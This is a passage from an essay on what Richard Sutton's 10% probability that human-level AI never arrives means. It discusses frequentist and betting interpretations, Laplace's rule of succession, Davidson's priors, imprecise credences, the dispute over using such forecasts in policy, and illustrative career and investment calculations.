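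Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by grind, meaning steady work and money, from progress by insight. People predict grind fairly well. Insight is harder to predict, and mathematicians seldom even try to say when someone will solve a famous problem. A good record of extrapolation is therefore relevant to the date of human-level AI if reaching it requires only more of what laboratories are already doing, but is of little use if it requires an idea that nobody has had.

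Sutton's slides partly support the view that progress comes from steady work at larger scale. He listed chess, Go, language and vision as fields in which researchers had thought human ideas were the key, until large-scale search, data and computation proved more important. But his own plan for human-level AI depended on solving what he called a "key technical problem" in how machines learn from experience, and he didn't say how long that would take.

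Even if the milestone record carries over, it is consistent with a wide range of dates. Levermore took his results as slight evidence against estimates more than 1.5 times nearer or further away than the experts'. Applying that factor to Sutton's 25-year median would give a range of about 17 to 37 years, or 2032 to 2052.

The tournament tests more directly whether people who are accurate about the short run should be trusted about the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks to humanity, and found correlations close to zero. But those estimates concerned catastrophe, not arrival dates, and 38 questions on mixed subjects could easily be too few to reveal a modest correlation. More of the questions will close in 2030. For now, the most accurate short-range forecasters don't share a view of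 the long run that others could adopt.

People's dates also may not depend on their shorter-term forecasts at all. Muehlhauser found that when he persuaded someone to change part of their reasoning, such as how to extrapolate past progress, their overall estimate rarely changed. He suspected that the parts they had discussed had never determined the date, and that this might be true of his own forecasts. If so, testing those parts wouldn't show whether the date is accurate.

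A forecaster who learns that progress has been faster than expected still has some reason to move an estimate earlier, particularly if the original date assumed slow progress in language or mathematics. Sutton's date did not depend on that assumption, because he thinks most of the problem lies outside language models. Even an excellent record on benchmarks has little bearing on his 10% estimate for "never", which depends mainly on whether humanity survives long enough to finish the work.

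## What a personal probability of 10% means and how far to rely on it

Richard Sutton gave a 10% chance that human-level AI never arrives, and how far to rely on that figure depends partly on what he meant by it. He could have meant it as a frequency, as a weather forecaster does when "10% chance of rain" describes how often it rains on days like this one. He could also have meant it as a price, like a bookmaker's 10%, or as "unlikely, but don't rule it out", which is what people often mean by "10%" in conversation.

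### A frequency with nothing to count

Some people object to probabilities for events that happen only once. To explain why, Scott Alexander uses the example of an urn with 400 white balls and 600 black ones in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. The chance of drawing a white ball is 40%, and anyone who doubts it can check by drawing a few hundred times and counting.

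To read Sutton's 10% as a frequency, one would need a class of projects similar to human-level AI and a count of those that never succeeded. Tom Davidson looked for similar projects in his 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, then Open Philanthropy. He considered technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build, and developments that transform work and society.

Such classes give some idea of how long success takes. They help much less in estimating the chance of never succeeding, because a project that hasn't succeeded yet may still do so. In 1900, people had tried for centuries to turn base metal into gold, and it would have seemed a clear example of something they would never achieve. Physicists have since done it with particle accelerators, in minute quantities and at enormous cost. Perpetual motion is a safer example of "never", but unlike a machine as capable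 as a person, it would violate known laws of physics.

Davidson suggests listing the technologies that people predicted between 1850 and 1920 and that seemed wildly ambitious at the time, then working out what share came true. That would be useful, but the share that hasn't come true yet would be only an upper limit on the share that never will, because some of those predictions might still come true.

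### A bet that nobody can collect

In the 1920s and 1930s, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently gave probability a meaning that doesn't depend on repeated trials. On their account, the bets a person would accept reveal their credence (their degree of belief, expressed as a probability). Someone with a 10% credence in an event considers $10 a fair price, whether buying or selling, for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens.

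The prices a person would pay for different tickets must be consistent with one another. Suppose someone would pay $50 for a ticket on arrival by 2040, $40 for one on later arrival and $20 for one on "never". Only one of the three can pay out its $100, so a person who buys them all for $110 is certain to lose at least $10. Sutton's 50, 40 and 10 add up to 100 and so avoid this loss, but 30, 30 and 40 would too, so the betting argument can show that a set of credences is consistent but not that it is sensible.

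It also has a problem when the ticket is on "never". The buyer loses if human-level AI arrives, but she can never collect, because no amount of waiting can confirm that it won't. If a catastrophe killed everyone first, nobody would be left to pay her. She should therefore refuse to pay even a dollar for the ticket, though she may be 99% sure that human-level AI will never arrive, and we could not infer her credence from her refusal.

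Reversing the bet doesn't help much. A ticket that pays $100 whenever human-level AI arrives can win but never definitely lose, and its price would depend more on dates and interest rates than on any doubt about eventual arrival. This is because money is worth less the longer one has to wait for it. At 3% interest, $100 in 25 years is worth about $48 today, so even someone certain that human-level AI would arrive in exactly 25 years shouldn't pay the $90 that Sutton's 90% seems to imply.

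Adding a deadline to a bet on "never" makes it payable, but the bettor then also wins if the event happens after the deadline, as in Mitchell Kapor's bet on the Turing test. Alternatively, one can ask a researcher, with no money at stake, whether she thinks "never" is more or less likely than drawing a red ball from an urn with 10 red balls among 100. One can then vary the number of red balls until she can't choose. This question is about "never" itself, although she loses nothing by answering carelessly.

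De Finetti thought that probabilities properly belong to events that somebody can verify, and on a strict version of that view "never" has no probability. Ramsey's account is less restrictive, because he treated a bet as one case of acting on a belief. He imagined a traveller at a crossroads who thinks he knows the way but could cross the fields to ask someone. The distance he would walk to ask measures his doubt. By the same standard, a 10% credence in "never" should affect how much a person would give up to prepare for a future without human-level AI. When Sutton gave his estimate in 2015, he advised planning for arrival, and nothing he recommended depended on the 10%.

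### A number in place of a phrase

On the slide about inevitability, Sutton wrote "Very probably, say 90%". Putting the words before the number suggests the third reading, in which the percentage is a more exact way of saying "very probably".

Alexander thinks this is reason enough to use numbers. Suppose a team of engineers concludes that people are very unlikely to reach Mars by 2050. They would say the same about Pluto and the Andromeda galaxy, though reaching Andromeda by then would require breaking the laws of physics. A scale from 0 to 100 can already distinguish these degrees of unlikelihood, so there is no need to invent a phrase for each and teach everyone what it means. "Unlikely" covers both a 5% chance and a 25% chance, though a space agency might well act differently on them.

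The same probability can still come from very different amounts of knowledge. Alexander compares a coin known to be fair with one that is biased in an unknown direction. The chance of heads is 50% for both, but seeing ten heads in a row would change someone's estimate only for the second coin. He argues that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, and that people who want to know how much evidence is behind it can ask. That is reasonable when the forecaster is available to answer, but a figure copied from a slide eleven years later usually comes without any account of the evidence.

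A coin-toss demonstration in Scientific American's *The Problem with Failing to Admit We Don’t Know* shows a related difference, between chance and ignorance. Before the toss, people give "50–50" as the chance of heads. After the toss, with the coin covered, they usually give the same answer more grudgingly, because the result is now fixed and they just don't know it. The chance that human-level AI never arrives involves both kinds of uncertainty. If no machine can match people, that is already a fact, and research might uncover it. Whether a war or a pandemic ends the research first is closer to a coin that hasn't landed.

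### Where a starting chance of never comes from

Alexander writes that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. Splitting the probability equally in the same way gives "never" 50% if the options are "some day" and "never", but 25% if they are "by 2030", "2031 to 2040", "after 2040" and "never". A forecaster who knows nothing has no reason to choose one list over the other, so this rule can't settle the probability of "never".

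#### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace offered a more disciplined way to start from ignorance. His rule of succession concerns repeated trials that each succeed with the same unknown probability *p*. Before any trials, it treats every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance that the first *n* trials all fail is then the average of (1 − *p*)ⁿ over all those values:

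∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1 / (*n* + 1)

Davidson counted each year of AI research from 1956 to 2020 as a trial, which makes 64 failures. After those, the chance that the next *m* years also fail is 65 / (65 + *m*):

- 65 more years: 50%
- 585 more years: 10%
- 6,435 more years: 1%

As *m* grows without limit, the chance of failure falls to zero. Laplace's rule therefore makes eventual success certain, whether there have been 64 failures or a million. Research fails forever only if *p* is exactly 0. The rule starts with a belief spread evenly from 0 to 1, which gives any single value a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

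Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys faced the same difficulty with scientific laws in a series of papers from 1919 to 1923. Under Laplace's assumptions, no number of observations could make it at all probable that a law holds without exception, yet scientists do come to believe such laws. Wrinch and Jeffreys concluded that a law must have some probability of its own before any observations, and proposed giving more to simpler laws. "Every attempt to build human-level AI will fail" has the form of a universal law, so it also needs its own starting probability.

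Once it has one, evidence can act on it. If someone gives "every attempt will fail" a weight of *w* and applies Laplace's rule to the rest, then after *n* failures the weight becomes

*w* / (*w* + (1 − *w*) / (*n* + 1))

With *w* at one in a thousand, 64 failures raise it to about 6%. This large increase comes mostly from the alternative, for which Laplace's rule implies an absurdly high 91% chance that researchers would have built AGI within ten years of starting. That figure also depends on the length of a trial, and nobody has a good reason to prefer one length. It is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly trials.

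#### Davidson's weight for "impossible"

Davidson kept Laplace's method but lowered the chance of success in the first year, with 1 in 300 as his central choice. This removes the early optimism, but the method still gives zero probability to AGI never arriving. He therefore assigned a separate probability to AGI being impossible, using 10% in his central and most optimistic calculations and 20% in his most sceptical one.

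He also tested how much a 20% weight would matter:

| Chance of success in the first year | AGI by 2036, with no weight on "impossible" | AGI by 2036, starting with 20% on "impossible" | Weight on "impossible" by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 21% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 23% |
| 1 in 50 | 12% | 7.9% | 37% |
| 1 in 10 | 18% | 5.9% | 67% |

For the values Davidson considers reasonable, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the weight on "impossible" in 2020 is close to what it was in 1956. His final figure is therefore mostly the one he started with, and he says he set these weights by intuition. He also raised them to allow for the view that AGI needs so many separate breakthroughs that a century of work would have almost no chance of producing it, so his figure for "impossible" includes the chance that AGI is possible but extremely hard.

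One commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a discussion of Davidson's framework, thought it made no sense to speak of a "first trial" in AI research. Davidson's defence is that the model doesn't need trials, because it can be read as a probability distribution over the total amount of research that AGI will require. That seems to answer the objection for estimates of when AGI will arrive. But the probabilities in the distribution still add up to 100%, so "never" gets none unless he sets some aside separately.

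#### When the attempts stop

Laplace's rule also assumes that the trials continue forever, whereas Sutton's main reason for "never" was that humanity might destroy itself and end them. A chance of never can then arise without any doubt that the project is feasible. Suppose human-level AI has a steady 2.7% chance of arriving each year, which makes arrival within 25 years about as likely as not. Suppose a catastrophe that ends the research for good has a 0.3% chance each year. The chance that the catastrophe comes first is

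0.3 / (2.7 + 0.3) = 10%

These rates are invented to reproduce Sutton's figure, and he gave no sign of having calculated it this way. But readers can dispute the rates. A risk of 0.3% a year amounts to about 26% over a century without human-level AI. Someone who thinks that is too high and halves the yearly risk would put the chance that human-level AI never arrives at about 5%.

### Round numbers and ranges

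Sutton's estimates of 25%, 50% and 10% are all multiples of five. If he would never have said 8% or 13%, his 10% stands for a range of opinions. For someone who uses only 1, 5, 10, 20, 25 and 50%, an answer of 10% covers about 7.5% to 15%. Alexander points to studies in which the best forecasters' precise figures were more accurate than rounded ones, so that events they rated at 23% happened closer to 23% of the time than 20%. But those forecasters had answered many questions with known outcomes, and nobody has had that kind of practice at predicting that something will never happen.

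People who answer 50% sometimes mean that they have no idea. Several surveys have asked the public about fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, and received suspiciously many answers of 50%. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced the excess to respondents who used "fifty-fifty" in this sense. The excess vanished when respondents were given a scale with explicit options instead of having to supply their own number. *What can we learn from the fifties?* warns that treating all such answers as ordinary probabilities biases the averages.

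AI researchers are more used to probabilities than the general public, so the effect is probably smaller among them. But the AI Impacts survey of 2023 also had people type in their own numbers, and the median answer for high-level machine intelligence within 40 years was 50%. Some of those respondents may have meant only that they didn't know. In the same survey, Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that an argument for very rapid progress after machines reach that level is broadly correct. The median answer was "even chance (41-60%)", as it had been the year before. This question had listed options, which should reduce the problem, and strong disagreement in both directions can also produce a median in the middle.

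A follow-up question could separate real estimates from answers that mean "I don't know". Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people to estimate their chance of living or dying in the next ten years, and then to say whether they had given a good estimate or didn't know. Surveys of AI researchers could do the same. Sutton's 50% is less suspect because he gave 25% for a date ten years earlier, and someone with no idea would have had little reason to give the earlier date a lower probability.

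#### The case for a range

Someone who can't choose between 5% and 20% for "never" could report both. Some philosophers and statisticians go further and say that her credence *is* the range, which they call an imprecise credence. Someone might give a range of 45% to 55% for heads on a coin that has been tested, and 5% to 95% on one that hasn't, though both ranges centre on 50%. If a ticket pays $100 should human-level AI never arrive, a person with a range of 5% to 20% would buy it for less than $5, sell it for more than $20, and not trade at prices in between.

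The main objection concerns what she does in between. The philosopher Adam Elga put it in 2010 with an example that works for AI too. Suppose her credence in human-level AI by 2040 is anywhere from 30% to 70%, and she knows that someone will offer her two bets, one after the other:

- Bet A: she loses $10 if it arrives by 2040 and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B: she wins $15 if it arrives by 2040 and loses $10 if it doesn't.

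Bet A has an expected loss of $2.50 if the probability is 70%, and bet B has the same expected loss if it is 30%. Her range therefore seems to allow her to refuse both, yet taking both would have earned her $5 whatever happened. Someone with a single credence would never refuse both, because bet A has an expected gain below 60% and bet B has one above 40%.

A defender can reply that the bettor should judge the two bets as a package. Elga rejected that because it makes the right answer to bet B depend on what she did about bet A, even though bet A no longer affects what she stands to win or lose. The dispute continues, but it is more about how to make decisions than how to report probabilities. A forecaster can publish a range without holding any theory about it, and a reader who has to act can check whether both ends of the range lead to the same decision.

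Experiments summarised in AI Impacts' *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* suggest that forecasters lose little trust by giving a range, though they may worry that it makes them look evasive. When people saw numerical uncertainty around a figure, they trusted the figure slightly less, but their trust in its source did not fall. Vague verbal warnings slightly reduced trust in the source.

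### The dispute over using the numbers in policy

In July 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argued that one group of AI forecasts deserves no role in government at all. Their essay, AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, is about the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They consider the ways in which a forecaster could justify such a number to a sceptic:

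- **From past cases.** An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Nothing similar exists for extinction by AI.
- **From theory.** Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency. Nobody has a comparable model of AI progress and governance.
- **From judgement.** A forecaster who can't explain a number can appeal to a good record. But skill at predicting elections may not carry over to extinction, and even an enormous record wouldn't reveal that someone overrates very rare events.

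They call what remains "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to the 2022 forecasting tournament, where AI experts spent months trying to persuade one another and the middle half still put the risk of extinction by AI before 2100 anywhere from 0.25% to 12%. They also argue that a state that restricts what people may do owes them reasons, and that a guess reasonable people can reject is a weak reason. They don't object to forecasting as research, or to companies and individuals using it if they find it useful.

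#### How far the argument applies to timelines

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism applies directly to human-level AI, which also has no good reference class. They criticise attempts to predict AGI from the computing power of the brain, which they think rest on much shakier assumptions than asteroid models do. They also want policymakers to ignore surveys that merely add up researchers' opinions, which are the source of most published timelines.

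Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about rare events matters less here, because it concerns the difference between 1% and one in a million, and Sutton's 25% and 50% are far higher. They also accept that people can forecast AI milestones, and that success in forecasting some is evidence of skill at forecasting others. They object to forecasts of AGI because nobody agrees what it is. In 2024, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it hardly mattered, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

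The estimate for "never" is less reliable than the estimates for dates, because no record of accuracy could support it. A reader also observed in a comment under the essay that an estimate of asteroid risk can leave out human decisions, whereas AI exists only because of them. Sutton's 10% includes whatever probability he gave to a successful ban, so a government that used it to decide whether to attempt a ban would be relying on a guess about its own decision.

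#### What refusing numbers leaves in place

Another reader asked whether the uncertainty counts against both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and that governments should prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. The first claim is a judgement of probability. A government that does nothing also makes one, because it is acting as if the risk were low enough to accept. Declining to state a number leaves the judgement in place and makes it harder for others to examine.

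They would answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That seems fair for restrictions, but the argument is weaker when a government is deciding how to train teachers or whether to fund a laboratory. Every option then leaves someone worse off, and the merits of each depend on what AI will be able to do.

Alexander's defence, which predates Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, is that people will convey their opinions anyway. A scientist forbidden to say "20%" will say "a little likely, but not super likely", and the audience will have to guess what that means. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that one can in principle assign probabilities to unique events, but they doubt that the number helps an audience untrained in using it. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, put the chance of AI catastrophe at 15% and called herself an optimist,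 which baffled experts who would have called the same figure alarming.

A probability seems most useful when someone needs it for a particular decision. In autumn 2005, the epidemiologist Larry Brilliant brought together experts in public health and technology to prepare for avian flu. According to *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the organisers first asked them for the probability that the virus would begin to spread efficiently between people within three years. That event had no precedent for this virus, but the question had a clear outcome, a near date and people who had to plan around the answer, all of which the question of whether human-level AI will ever arrive lacks.

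### A career decision and a long-term investment

Poor support for a probability matters only if a different probability would change the decision. In the two invented cases below, a forecaster at the start of 2027 gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2041, spread evenly over those 15 years. The forecaster then raises the chance that it never arrives from 5% to 30%, and lowers the chance that it arrives after 2041 from 45% to 20%.

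The first case is an accountant who plans to retire at the end of 2041. She can spend two years retraining, at a total cost of $100,000 in fees and lost pay, and then earn an extra $12,000 a year for 13 years. The example assumes that human-level AI would wipe out the extra pay when it arrived. Allowing for the chance of that, she can expect about 9.3 years of extra pay, worth $112,000, so retraining is worthwhile. Her decision depends on the chance of arrival by 2041, and retraining stops being worthwhile if that exceeds about 63%. The chance that human-level AI never arrives doesn't affect her decision, because she would earn the same extra pay whether it arrived after she retired or not at all.

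A change in her probability of "never" would affect her decision only if it also changed her probability of arrival by 2041. Suppose she had begun with 70% by 2041, 25% later and 5% never, and moved to 45%, 25% and 30%. The fall from 70% to 45% would raise the value of retraining from $94,000 to $116,000 and change her decision.

In the second case, a foundation can build a college for surgeons for $50 million. The college would provide benefits worth $1 million a year for 200 years, or until human-level AI made human surgeons unnecessary, if that happened sooner. This case assumes that any probability of arrival after 2041 is spread evenly up to 2100.

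| Decision | Cost | Expected benefit if never is 5% | Expected benefit if never is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | $100,000 | $112,000 | $112,000 |
| College, with every year counting equally | $50 million | $34 million | $73 million |
| College, with future benefits discounted at 4% a year | $50 million | $13.4 million | $14.8 million |

If the foundation cares as much about people in 2200 as about people today, whether to build the college depends on the chance that human-level AI never arrives. The college is worth building if that chance is above about 15%. The foundation can decide without an exact figure if it can judge which side of 15% the chance falls on, but a range of 5% to 20% would be too wide to settle the decision.

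At a discount rate of 4% a year, which an ordinary investor might use, the benefits after 2100 are worth almost nothing. So if the chance that human-level AI never arrives increases to 30%, the college's value rises by only about a tenth, and it is a bad investment either way.

The calculation also assumes that "never" means people carry on without human-level AI and still need surgeons. If the extra 25 points stood for catastrophes between 2042 and 2100, these would end the need for the college's surgeons on the same dates that human-level AI would otherwise have ended it. The college's value would stay at $34 million, and the foundation should not build it. With Sutton's 10% in place of the 5% or 30%, and every year counted equally, the college would be worth about $42 million if the 10% meant that human-level AI was impossible to build, and about $26 million if it meant that humanity had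 destroyed itself by 2100.
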